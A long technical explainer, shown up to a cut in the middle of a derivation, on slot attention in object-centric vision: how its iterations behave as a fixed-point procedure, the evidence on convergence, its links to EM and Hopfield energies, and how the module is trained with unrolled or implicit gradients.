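# Slot attention as a fixed point: implicit gradients, test-time iterations and the comparison with recurrent processing in the brain

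## What is slot attention, and what happens in one iteration?

Slot attention is a neural network module that sorts the features of an image into a few groups. It takes in a large set of feature vectors, one for each position in the image, and outputs a few vectors, called slots, each of which should come to represent one object or region. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) because the representations in ordinary image networks do not capture how a scene is composed of parts. Such a network may detect something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere, but nothing in its output links the red to the cube. Giving each object its own vector keeps its color and shape together. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to "object files", a term from cognitive psychology for temporary mental records that can hold any kind of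 object.

Slot attention starts with random slots and repeatedly applies the same update to them, while the image features stay fixed. Each application of the update to all the slots is one iteration. Because the update and the features stay the same, we can ask whether the slots eventually stop changing and whether training could exploit that. We can also compare this repetition with recurrent processing in the brain. Recurrent processing theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, links visual awareness to feedback and lateral signalling in sensory cortex, which continue after the first feedforward pass.

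### The inputs

Before slot attention is applied, an encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. In the original work, the encoder is a small convolutional network (a stack of learned local filters). Slot attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the encoder preserves each feature's position by adding to its vector a learned code for its distance from the four borders of the grid. The grid is then flattened into a set of N vectors.

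Two learned linear maps turn each feature into a key, which the module uses for matching, and a value, which carries the content that a slot will absorb. Locatello and colleagues write these projections inside the loop in their pseudocode, but the features never change, and the code that Google Research released computes keys and values once, before the loop starts. (The pseudocode also counts from 0 to T, which read literally gives one round too many. The released code runs exactly T.)

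Each slot starts as a mean vector μ plus Gaussian noise scaled by a vector σ. All slots share μ and σ, which are learned during training. The sizes from the original model for 128 × 128 pixel images illustrate the shapes. Its encoder keeps full resolution, so N is the number of pixels.

| Quantity | Shape | Size in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | N × D each | 16,384 × 64 |
| Slots | K × D | 7 × 64 |
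| Attention matrix | N × K | 16,384 × 7 |
| Updates | K × D | 7 × 64 |

### One iteration

First the module normalises each slot (layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread) and maps it to a query. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score for how well that slot matches that feature. Dividing by √D keeps the scores in a workable range, and a softmax turns them into shares:

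$$\mathrm{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{i,l}}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(\mathrm{inputs})\, q(\mathrm{slots})^{T}$$

Here i runs over features and j and l run over slots. The important design choice is that the denominator sums over slots, so each feature's attention weights across the slots add up to one. Suppose a feature scores 2 with one slot and 0 with two others. The first slot gets a weight of about 0.79. If the second slot's score rises to 2 as well, the first slot's weight drops to 0.47, though its own score is unchanged. This is all that "competition" between slots means, and it is the only way one slot affects another. Standard attention normalises over the inputs instead, so every slot can attend to the same region. When Locatello and colleagues tried this normalisation, performance fell significantly on both of their tasks.

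Next, each slot collects a weighted mean of the values:

$$\mathrm{updates} = W^{T} v(\mathrm{inputs}), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\mathrm{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \mathrm{attn}_{l,j}}$$

This time the sum runs over the N features. Each slot receives an average whether it covers half the image or a few pixels, so the size of its region does not inflate the update. Replacing the mean with a weighted sum made training less stable and lowered the scores.

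A gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines the mean with the slot's previous value. The GRU is a small learned network whose gates control how much of the old value to keep. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer then computes a correction, which is added to the slot. Both networks process each slot separately, using the same weights for all slots. Locatello and colleagues call the MLP optional.

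### Why the slots must start out different

If all K slots began with identical values, they would produce identical queries. Each feature's attention would be split equally among the slots, with 1/K going to each, so every slot would receive the same plain average over the image. The GRU and MLP share their weights across slots, so they would return K identical results, and the slots would stay identical however many iterations followed.

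The noise in the starting values prevents this. Chang, Griffiths and Levine (2022) describe the underlying symmetry in *Object Representations as Fixed Points*. Many assignments of objects to slots explain an image equally well, and the random first guess picks one of them, so the network's weights need not encode a choice. An alternative is to learn a separate starting distribution for each slot. Locatello and colleagues found that this helped slightly in their supervised task and hurt in the unsupervised one, and it rules out adding slots later without retraining. Even with random starting values, slots can grow similar after some updates, and according to *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) the module then has trouble separating them again.

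The formal name for the symmetry is permutation equivariance. If you shuffle the starting slots, the outputs come out shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged. Shuffling the input features has no effect at all. With permutation matrices π_i for the inputs and π_s for the slots,

$$\mathrm{SlotAttention}(\pi_i \cdot \mathrm{inputs},\ \pi_s \cdot \mathrm{slots}) = \pi_s \cdot \mathrm{SlotAttention}(\mathrm{inputs},\ \mathrm{slots})$$

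The sums over features and over slots do not depend on order, and every other operation treats each slot alike. Slot 3 therefore has no fixed role such as "the leftmost object", and a user can change the number of slots after training. The module also never has just one good answer for an image, because if seven distinct slots describe a scene well, so do all 5,040 orderings of them.

### Fixed points, attractors, basins and residuals

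One iteration is a function f that takes the current slots S and the image features X and returns new slots. A fixed point is a set of slots that f leaves unchanged, meaning S = f(S, X). An attractor is a fixed point that nearby states converge to, and its basin is the set of all states that converge to it. The residual measures how far the slots are from settling by the size of the change one more iteration makes, relative to the size of the slots.

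A toy example with invented numbers shows all four. It has four features on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two slots that start at 0.5 and −0.1. Nothing in it is learned, so each feature serves as its own key and value, and the weighted mean becomes the next slot. After one iteration the slots are at 0.68 and −0.68. Over the next four iterations they move to ±1.17, ±1.39, ±1.43 and ±1.44, and then stay there to two decimal places. One slot now represents the positive features and the other the negative ones.

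The pair (1.44, −1.44) is an attractor, and its basin contains every start in which the first slot is larger than the second. The reversed pair (−1.44, 1.44) is the other attractor, as equivariance requires. There is also a fixed point at (0, 0), where both slots hold the average of everything. It is not an attractor, because a tiny difference between the slots grows about two and a half times with each iteration, but two slots that start exactly equal reach it and stay there. The residual is about 3% after the third iteration and 0.4% after the fourth. A small residual does not by itself show convergence, since slots that drift slowly without ever stopping also have one.

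None of this is guaranteed to hold for a trained model, where a learned update acts on seven slots of 64 numbers each, or 448 dimensions in total. Chang and colleagues measured residuals close to zero in trained slot attention, but they had no proof that it converges.

### Two tasks, and a loss after the last iteration

Locatello and colleagues trained the module in two ways. One was object discovery, in which the network reconstructs an image from its slots without labels. A decoder copies each slot onto a small grid, adds position codes, and expands the grid into a full-size picture with three colour channels and one mask channel, which marks where that picture should show. A softmax across slots makes the masks sum to one at every pixel, and the masked pictures add up to the reconstruction. Training minimises the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the original. This loss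 does not specify what an object is. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the module has no built-in definition of an object either and could equally well cluster colours or patches of space, so whether slots line up with objects depends on the task and the data.

Property prediction uses labels, but these contain no object outlines. A small classifier, shared by all slots, predicts one object's position, shape, material, colour and size from each slot. The slots come in no particular order, so an algorithm first finds the best one-to-one matching between predictions and true objects, and the loss compares matched pairs. On scenes with up to ten objects, this model reached an average precision of 94.3% when position errors did not count, and 56.0% when the predicted position had to be within 0.5 units of the true one (coordinates run from −3 to 3).

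Both tasks used three iterations in training and applied the loss only to the slots after the third. The loss therefore constrains the slots after the first two iterations only indirectly, and does not constrain the result of a fourth at all. In the object discovery model, the attention maps still group parts of several objects together at the first iteration but already pick out single objects at the second. Training with more than three iterations slowed learning enough to lower the scores within the same number of training steps. In the property task, applying a loss at every iteration improved precision but required more computation. Running extra iterations only at test time generally helped, though the loss does not guarantee this.

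### CLEVR6, CLEVR10 and foreground ARI

Most of the numbers come from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes, each with three to ten simple solids, such as cubes, spheres and cylinders, on a plain background. CLEVR10 is the full dataset. CLEVR6 keeps only the scenes with at most six objects, so a model can train on CLEVR6 and be tested on the more crowded scenes in CLEVR10.

The usual score for segmentation is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It treats a segmentation as a grouping of pixels and asks, for every pair of pixels, whether the prediction and the true segmentation agree on putting them together or apart. DeepMind's *segmentation_metrics.py*, the implementation that Locatello and colleagues used, first gives each pixel to its highest-scoring mask. Let R count the ordered pairs of pixels that share both a true object and a predicted mask, A the pairs that share a true object,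 B the pairs that share a predicted mask, and n the number of pixels. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{n(n-1)}$$

E is the value of R expected by chance, so a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, or 100%. Foreground ARI applies the formula only to object pixels.

Because foreground ARI ignores background pixels, a mask that covers a cube and half the floor behind it scores as well as one that follows the cube's outline. Locatello and colleagues report that the background typically spreads evenly across the slots, and this does not affect the score.

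Critics also disagree about which errors the score forgives. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) contrasts it with measures that penalise cutting one object into several pieces. In *When Slots Compete* (2026), Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues object that it rewards masks that are too large. They left it out of their results even though their method raised it from 32.24 to 64.11 on one dataset. Working through the formula suggests that which errors it forgives depends on how many objects a picture has. With two objects of equal size, cutting one in half still scores about 0.75, while merging them scores 0. With a single object, any cut scores 0, and DeepMind's code returns a perfect 1 for one mask over the whole image.

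That would account for an odd result in *SPOT* (2023), which presents a later slot-based model. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, one mask over the entire image scored a foreground ARI of 49.9, the highest of any method compared. Under DeepMind's convention, 49.9 would be the percentage of test images with one labelled object. Slot attention scored 12.3 on Pascal VOC and 21.4 on COCO, another set of photographs. One remedy, from *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023), is to split the score into precision, which falls when masks cover several objects, and recall, which falls when masks divide objects into pieces.

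CLEVR scenes always contain at least three objects, so the single-mask trick would score 0 on them. On CLEVR6, slot attention scored 98.8%, the same as IODINE, an earlier and much slower model. A version that replaced the module with a plain MLP scored 60.4%. These scores are a good measure of how well the model tells simple objects apart, but they don't reliably indicate how it would perform on photographs.

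### Decoder masks and attention masks

A slot attention model can produce two different segmentations of the same image. The 98.8% is for the masks that the decoder computes from the finished slots. The attention matrix inside the module gives a second set of masks, since each of its columns shows how much of every feature went to one slot. For the property model, which has no image decoder, Locatello and colleagues scored the attention masks on CLEVR10 and got 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

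The gap of about 21 points can't be attributed to attention masks alone, because the task, dataset and image resolution also differ. *SPOT* compares the two kinds of mask more cleanly by taking both from the same model. On MOVi-C, a synthetic dataset built from scanned everyday objects, the decoder masks scored 52.3 and the attention masks 57.9; on Pascal the two were almost equal. The attention masks are more direct evidence of whether the iterations settle, because each iteration recomputes them.

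### How much of this is just clustering?

The toy case above was a form of soft k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point fractionally to several cluster centres, moves each centre to the weighted mean of its points, and repeats. Slot attention adds learned projections and a learned update, and it measures similarity with a dot product instead of the distance used in classical soft k-means. Because of the dot product, *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) relates it to a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which describe clusters of directions rather than positions.

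To test what the learned parts contribute, Locatello and colleagues replaced the key, query and value projections and the layer normalisations with the identity function, dropped the GRU, and used the weighted mean as the next slot. The result is soft k-means with a dot-product score. On CLEVR6 it reached 75.5% foreground ARI (standard deviation 3.8 points), against 98.8% for the full module.

So clustering without the learned update accounts for much of the performance, beating the MLP baseline by about 15 points. The encoder and decoder still learned from the reconstruction error, though, so training could shape the features to suit a simple clustering rule. The learned update adds the remaining 23 points, but it also makes the behaviour hard to predict, because each step of ordinary k-means is known to improve a particular quantity and no one has identified such a quantity for the GRU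 version.

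## Does slot attention settle into a fixed point?

The claim that slot attention converges can mean that a fixed point exists for a given image, that the iterations approach a fixed point from the random starting slots, or that the fixed point is a good segmentation, with one object per slot. Each of these can be true while the next is false, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

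The stripped-down module from the soft k-means ablation has a fixed point for every image, because slots that all equal the average of the features stay where they are, like the pair at (0, 0) in the earlier toy example. This fixed point is useless because the slots are identical. The full module isn't guaranteed to have even that one, since its MLP adds a correction to the slots at every iteration and nothing in the architecture forces those corrections to cancel. In practice, the important question is whether the iterations reach a fixed point where the slots differ.

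### What the measurements show

Chang and colleagues, who reported the near-zero residuals mentioned earlier, worked mainly with SLATE, which pairs slot attention with a transformer decoder. They concluded from the residuals that slot attention appears to converge approximately, and they add that there is no theoretical explanation yet of whether the slots optimise any well-defined objective.

They also replaced plain iteration with Broyden's method, a standard algorithm that searches for slots where f(S, X) − S is zero. With the same gradient estimate and at most seven steps, the model followed the same learning curve as with plain iteration. This is consistent with both methods finding similar points, though either may stop short of a fixed point after seven steps.

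Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more detailed numbers in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*. Their method, preheating, uses a small network to predict from the image roughly where the slots will end up, and starts the iterations from that prediction. They trained on COCO photographs for 100,000 steps and recorded the residual at each of the three iterations.

| Training step | Residuals with preheating | Residuals without preheating |
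|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57, 0.45, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.44 |
| 30,000 | 1.01, 0.56, 0.25 | 1.02, 0.81, 0.27 |
| 60,000 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.16 | 0.79, 0.40, 0.18 |

Zhao and colleagues read the table as showing that the change always decays and stabilises. It does decay in every row, but a module whose third iteration still moves the slots by 18% of their size has not stopped. If each later change were 0.45 times the one before, the ratio of 0.18 to 0.40, further iterations could move the slots by about another 15% of their size in total. Three numbers can't establish that the ratio would hold. They are consistent with a module that settles, one that keeps drifting ever more slowly, and one that ends up cycling between a few states.

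*Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022), which proposes learning the starting slots, provides a more indirect test. One of its weaker variants, I-QSA, reached an overlap score of 59.3 on dog photographs when trained with three iterations and 80.5 with seven, but more iterations brought no further gain. The full method reached 82.5 with only three, which the paper takes as evidence that good starting slots help the module approximate the fixed point. That is plausible, but a segmentation score is a poor measure of convergence because masks can stop improving while the slots are still changing.

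### Why a useful module cannot be a global contraction

Zhao and colleagues justify preheating with Banach's fixed-point theorem. Citing the query optimization paper, they write that the slot attention update is usually a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some factor α below 1. The theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. After i iterations at most αⁱ of the initial distance to that point remains, so slots that start closer also finish closer. But in an appendix they call the argument "an illustrative theoretical motivation rather than a rigorous global guarantee".

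The retreat was necessary. A short argument, which is elementary and not taken from any of these papers, shows that no module that separates objects can be a contraction over all possible slots. It needs only permutation equivariance, which *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024), a survey, lists among the proven properties of slot attention. Suppose the update f has a single fixed point S*, and let π be any reordering of the slots. Then

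$$f(\pi S^*, X) = \pi f(S^*, X) = \pi S^*$$

so the reordered slots are a fixed point too. Since there is only one, πS* must equal S* for every reordering, and that is possible only if all the slots are identical. The masks of identical slots contain no information.

A contraction would make the slots more alike from the first iteration, even if slot attention, which runs for only three, never reached this useless state. Take S and a copy with slots 1 and 2 swapped. The distance between these two states is √2 times the distance between slot 1 and slot 2, and a contraction shrinks it at every iteration. The same holds for every other pair, so each iteration would reduce the differences that the random start gave the slots. This is easy to test by tracking the distances between slots during the iterations. If any pair moves apart even once, the update is not a contraction in Euclidean distance.

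Learned starting slots don't solve the problem, because the argument is about the update rather than the starting point. The update can still have local attractors. It may well contract near each one, and Banach's theorem then applies within a region that the update maps into itself. Each of the 5,040 orderings of seven distinct slots gives a separate attractor, and there may be others that group the image differently, as there are in k-means.

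If the update contracts only locally, around each of several attractors, preheating makes sense because it moves the slots nearer to one of them. Under global contraction, it would push the slots towards being identical. Shrinking residuals can't distinguish these cases, because they track a single trajectory, while contraction concerns the distance between trajectories.

As a stress test, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the slots almost entirely with noise on 1,000 of the 100,000 training steps, and the final scores barely changed (an ARI over all pixels of 29.1 instead of 29.3). This shows that training tolerates an occasional bad target for the preheating network. Testing whether the iterations pull disturbed slots back would require disturbing the slots of a trained model and continuing to iterate.

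### Two slots and two features

A toy calculation, which uses invented numbers and is not a published result, illustrates the difference between slots merging and separating. One feature is at −1 and another at +1, two slots start at a and −a, and the model has no learned parts. A number b sets the sharpness of the softmax, and the larger b is, the more of each feature goes to the slot that matches it better.

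The slot at a takes a share e^(ba)/(e^(ba) + e^(−ba)) of the feature at +1 and the remaining share of the feature at −1. Its two shares add up to one, so its weighted mean is simply the first share minus the second:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \frac{e^{ba}-e^{-ba}}{e^{ba}+e^{-ba}} = \tanh(b\,a)$$

Placing the slots symmetrically loses no generality, because attention depends only on the difference between them. Slots starting at any p and q move to ±tanh(b(p − q)/2) after one iteration and stay symmetric.

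If b is at most 1, the only solution of a = tanh(ba) is a = 0, and the slots merge. When b is below 1, the update is a global contraction with α = b and behaves as the general argument predicts. When b is above 1, the merged state becomes unstable and two attractors appear, one for each labelling.

| Sharpness b | Where slots starting at ±0.1 end up | Position after three iterations |
|---|---|---|
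| 0.5 | 0 | ±0.012 |
| 1 | 0 | ±0.099 |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | ±0.318 |
| 2 | ±0.9575 | ±0.636 |
| 4 | ±0.999 | ±0.999 |

The case b = 1 shows that a small residual can be mistaken for convergence. Each iteration changes the slots by only 0.3%, but they need about 450 iterations to cover half the distance to their fixed point.

With b = 2, the slot that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954, and tends to 0.9575. Near zero, the distance between the slots roughly doubles with each iteration. Near the attractor, the remaining error shrinks about sixfold each time. Stopping after three iterations therefore leaves the slot at 0.636, well short of its limit.

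| Iteration | Position | Change from the previous position | Residual | Share of the feature at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | | | 60% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.097 | 0.97 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.178 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.260 | 0.69 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.218 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.082 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 98% |

The residual is the size of the slot's step divided by the size of the slot. It falls from the beginning, even though the steps grow for three iterations, because the slot grows faster. Slot growth alone probably doesn't explain the falling residuals on COCO late in training, where the first change is 79% of the slot's size and the second is 40%. After the first change, a slot can be at most 1.79 times its original size, so the second change is at most 0.72 of the original size, which is smaller than the first. The same check is inconclusive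 at training step 100, where the residuals are 0.62 and 0.54, because the second change could be as large as 0.54 × 1.62 = 0.87 of the original size.

The last column of the table is relevant to segmentation. The first slot has the larger share of the feature at +1 from the start, so a hard mask, which assigns each feature to its highest-scoring slot, is correct before any iteration. The mask is correct even when the slots are merging. With b = 0.5, the first slot has 50.3% of its feature after three iterations and the hard mask is still perfect, though the two slots are almost the same vector and would be of little use to a decoder. A correct mask is therefore weak evidence that the slots have settled or that they differ much.

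The threshold at b = 1 is a special case of a more general rule for the stripped-down update. When the slots have nearly merged, let δ be one slot's small deviation from their average. To a first approximation, one iteration turns δ into bCδ, where C is the covariance matrix of the features. Slots separate along a direction only if b times the variance of the features in that direction exceeds 1. The variance is 1 in the toy, which puts the threshold at b = 1. In the four-feature example of the previous section it was 2.5, so differences grew about 2.5 times per iteration. The full module fixes the sharpness at 1/√D, but its learned projections can stretch the features, so training can in principle move the module across the threshold.

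*When Attention Collapses* (2026) describes a setting where slots do merge. Each input token mixes a strong source with a weak one. The strong source pulls all slots in the same direction, and they converge to the same representation, which the paper calls a shared fixed point. The argument is heuristic because it leaves out how competition might drive the slots apart. Still, the variance rule gives one reason to expect merging, since slots that differ along the weak source drift back together if that source contributes little variance. The paper proposes reducing the evidence in a token after the first slot has attended to it, so that the next slot receives a different input. This processes the slots in sequence, so they are no longer symmetric.

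### The analogy with expectation-maximisation

Another way to prove convergence, besides contraction, is to find a quantity that no iteration makes worse. Expectation-maximisation (EM), the classic example, fits a mixture model, which assumes that each data point came from one of K components. The E-step uses the current components to compute the probability that each point came from each component. The M-step re-estimates every component from the points, weighted by those probabilities. Neither step can lower the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, so the ELBO must level off if it has an upper limit.

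The attention matrix in slot attention looks like the result of an E-step, and the weighted mean looks like an M-step. Chang and colleagues cite this resemblance as their reason for treating the module as a fixed-point procedure. They argue that if each iteration did improve the ELBO, the module's fixed points would be local maxima of that bound.

The match depends on which mixture model one has in mind. *Attention* (2023), which derives several attention mechanisms from one probabilistic framework, claims an exact equivalence between the basic slot update, without its recurrent network, and an EM step for a Gaussian mixture. In the mixture over directions that *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* prefers, layer normalisation plays the part of the unit-length requirement, and the weights of the mixture components have no explicit counterpart in the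 module. Expanding a squared distance shows how a Gaussian mixture differs from scoring with a dot product:

$$-\tfrac{b}{2}\|x-s\|^2 = b\langle s,x\rangle - \tfrac{b}{2}\|s\|^2 - \tfrac{b}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every slot and cancels in the softmax, but the middle term remains. A pure dot product therefore favors long slots, which a Gaussian mixture with equal weights would not do. The two sets of assignments agree only while all slots have the same length, and a weighted mean does not keep their lengths equal.

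The GRU creates a bigger gap. If its gate only moved each slot part of the way from its old value to the weighted mean, a Gaussian version of the bound would still never fall, because going part of the way to the best point is still an improvement. But the GRU moves the slot towards a learned, nonlinear function of the mean and the old slot, and the MLP adds a correction. Training adjusts both to reduce the error after the last iteration, and the loss doesn't reward progress on a fixed objective at each step. Chang and colleagues point out that slot attention and an earlier model, neural expectation maximization, were both also tried in versions that perform a variant of EM on a well-defined mixture model. In both cases a recurrent network extracted better representations, so the researchers kept it and gave up the guarantee.

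### Modern Hopfield networks, where a proof exists

Modern Hopfield networks use almost the same ingredients and do come with a convergence proof. A Hopfield network is an associative memory: it stores patterns and, given a partial or noisy query, iterates towards the stored pattern that fits best. In Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, the query ξ and the matrix X of stored patterns follow the rule

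$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^T \xi)$$

which is also the attention rule of transformers. Ramsauer and colleagues construct an energy that this rule never increases. It is the sum of a convex and a concave function, and known results about such sums show that the energy converges. Their second theorem adds that the changes in the query shrink to zero, and that the query itself converges if the energy has only finitely many stationary points. So even here vanishing residuals and convergence are separate statements.

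Some fixed points lie near a single stored pattern, others average a group of similar patterns, and when no pattern stands out, there is one near the average of all the patterns. When the patterns are well separated, a single update typically gets very close to the fixed point.

The proof doesn't transfer to slot attention because the softmax runs over a different set. In the Hopfield rule, each query spreads its attention over the stored patterns, independently of the other queries. In slot attention, each feature instead spreads its attention over the slots. *Attention* describes this as a difference in assumptions about hidden links, with each query connected to a single input in the Hopfield rule and each input connected to a single slot in slot attention.

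If a Hopfield network stores the patterns −1 and +1, its update for a query a is tanh(ba). With b = 2, queries that start at 0.2 and 0.1 both converge to 0.9575, because each minimizes its own energy independently. In slot attention, two slots with the same starting values converge to 0.9575 and −0.9575, splitting the features between them, because the feature at −1 goes mostly to whichever slot is lower.

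### An energy for simplified slot attention

Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, looked for an energy with competition included. They treat slots as particles that move under repeated attention. Their simplified slot attention (SSA) strips out the learned parts as the soft k-means ablation did, and leaves only the competition, with sharpness β, and the weighted mean:

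$$s_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{\sum_j w_{ij}} \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad (w_{1j}, \dots, w_{Kj}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta\langle s_1,x_j\rangle, \dots, \beta\langle s_K,x_j\rangle\big)$$

The toy above is this rule with two features. To find an energy, Joy and colleagues began with the objective of soft k-means and replaced distances with dot products. The result has no lower limit, because longer slots always score better. They therefore added a penalty on the length of the slots:

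$$E = \tfrac12\sum_i\|s_i\|^2 - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\langle s_i,x_j\rangle + \tfrac1\beta\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

Minimising the energy E over the weights gives the slot attention softmax, but minimising it over the slots gives the weighted sum of the features, not the weighted mean that slot attention uses. E is therefore the energy for a different rule, called unnormalised simplified slot attention (USSA).

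In the toy example, the two rules coincide because the features are balanced, which makes each slot's weights add up to one. This does not hold in general. With b = 2, the energy drops at every iteration, from −0.70 to −1.02 at the attractor, compared with −0.69 for merged slots.

USSA's energy has the same structure as the Hopfield energy: with the weights at their optimal values, it is one convex function minus another. The standard procedure for minimising such functions gives the USSA update rule, so Ramsauer and colleagues' method of proof should extend to USSA. This argument appears in neither paper, but if it is right, the softmax over slots does not prevent a convergence proof. The difficulty in SSA comes from the second normalisation, which divides by each slot's total weight.

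USSA also shows that a convergence guarantee is of little use by itself. In the limit of a very sharp softmax, splitting a cluster lowers the energy only when the dot products between the two halves sum to a negative number. Otherwise, a single large cluster is favored. When Joy and colleagues ran USSA with ten slots on 1,000 random points, only one slot was left by the twelfth iteration. On a photograph of a cat, two slots remained, one for the cat and one for the background. The weighted mean prevents this collapse because the average a slot receives isn't scaled down when the slot gets little attention.

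They then compared the rules on Pascal VOC, using six slots and 196 features per image from DINO, an image network trained without labels. DINO stayed frozen, so the features could not adapt to the grouping rule. The table gives the mean best overlap (mBO), foreground ARI and the error in reconstructing the DINO features, each averaged over three training runs. The mBO is the average overlap between each true object and the predicted mask that best covers it.

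| Method | mBO, attention masks | mBO, decoder masks | Foreground ARI, attention masks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 0.382 |
| SSA | 37.4 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 0.390 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 0.417 |
| k-means | 30.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 0.425 |
| USSA | 19.2 | 22.2 | 49.9 | 0.464 |

SSA has no learned parts in its grouping step, yet its attention masks score within a point of the full module's on overlap. For decoder masks, the gap is three points. Joy and colleagues conclude that competition already provides a clustering mechanism, on which the learned parts operate. This conclusion fits these data better than the CLEVR6 results, where the comparable ablation lost 23 points of foreground ARI, probably because DINO features already place patches of the same object close together and so leave less for a simple rule to do.

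USSA's 49.9 is the same score that *SPOT* reported on Pascal VOC for one mask over the whole image. One would expect this score from a rule that has collapsed to a single slot, and it is a good reason to ignore foreground ARI on this dataset.

None of this shows that SSA converges. Joy and colleagues say their energy doesn't cover SSA, and they leave its fixed points and convergence to future work. They also suggest that the GRU acts like a step size, so that each update is a partial step down an energy such as E, but they haven't tested this.

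### A version with an explicit objective

In *Meta-probabilistic Modeling*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead design a model whose inner iterations have an objective from the start. They treat each image as a small dataset of pixels with its own cluster centres, which correspond to slots. An encoder maps the pixels into a learned space, where each iteration computes soft assignments from squared distances. It then moves each centre to the weighted mean of its features, with an added pull towards 100 object prototypes shared by all images.

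They prove that neither step lowers a surrogate version of the ELBO, which replaces the decoder with a simpler function of the encoder's output. Slot attention lacks this guarantee. To obtain it, the model uses distances instead of dot products and omits the GRU and the MLP. The guarantee covers only the surrogate, whereas the outer training loop optimises the ELBO with the actual decoder, which the inner iterations may not improve.

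Zhang and Wang tested two versions on Tetrominoes, a dataset of simple images that each contain three block shapes. Both use the same kind of inner updates but decode the centres into an image differently. The additive version, which blends the decoded images with masks as slot attention does, reached an ARI of 96.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Their own implementation of slot attention reached 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. The mixture version, where each pixel belongs to one decoded object, scored 52.9%, well below an ordinary Gaussian mixture at 77.4%, because it tended to merge objects with similar colours or shapes. An inner loop that provably increases its objective can therefore still produce a poor segmentation, depending on the decoder.

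Zhang and Wang argue from the structural resemblance that slot attention works mainly because it is implicitly a model of this kind, and only secondarily because of attention. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they don't check whether slot attention's own iterations improve any such objective.

Their results do agree with the toy on one point. The objective contains an entropy term that favours even assignments, which they had to scale down to a hundredth of its normal weight. The ARI dropped sharply as they raised the weight. A high weight makes the assignments more uniform and suppresses the clusters, while a low weight sharpens the assignments, much as a large b does in the toy.

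## How can it be trained without backpropagating through every iteration?

Training a network involves computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards from the loss with the chain rule. This is harder for slot attention because it uses the same weights in every iteration, so a change to one weight alters the slots several times, and each alteration carries over into the next iteration.

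### Going back through every iteration

The standard method is unrolled backpropagation, which treats the iterations as a stack of identical layers and goes back through each one. Let z_t be the slots after iteration t, written as one long vector, x the image features and w the module's weights, so that z_t = f(z_{t−1}, x) with f depending on w. Let J_t be the Jacobian of iteration t, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the slots passes through that iteration. After T iterations the gradient is a sum with one term per iteration, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *On Training Implicit Models*:

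$$\frac{dz_T}{dw} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}(z_{t-1}, x)$$

With three iterations, a weight's effect on the last update enters the sum directly. Its effect on the second update is multiplied by J₃, and its effect on the first is multiplied by J₂ and then J₃.

Evaluating this sum requires storing the intermediate results of every iteration, including the attention weights, the GRU gates and the MLP activations. In the original CLEVR model, one attention matrix has 114,688 entries per image, and each iteration needs a few arrays of that size. The keys are larger, with about a million entries, but the module computes them only once, while the memory for these arrays grows with the number of iterations.

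Multiplying the Jacobians causes more trouble than the memory use. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With seven iterations, the first iteration's contribution to the gradient passes through six Jacobians. If each has a spectral norm of 2, they can magnify it up to 64 times, or up to 15,625 times if each norm is 5. Norms well below 1 make the early contributions vanish.

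An update that moves two slots apart can't be a contraction, as the previous section showed, so its Jacobian must have a spectral norm above 1 for some slot states. When Chang and colleagues unrolled seven iterations in SLATE, the norm grew during training. Once they removed gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, the gradients exploded.

### Differentiating the fixed point itself

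Suppose the iterations do reach a fixed point z*, so that z* = f(z*, x). If a weight changes slightly, the fixed point moves, and it must still satisfy the equation. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dw} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

where J is the Jacobian at z*. The weight appears on the right in two ways, because it changes the update directly and also moves the slots that the update acts on. Collecting the terms in dz*/dw and applying the chain rule to the loss ℓ yields

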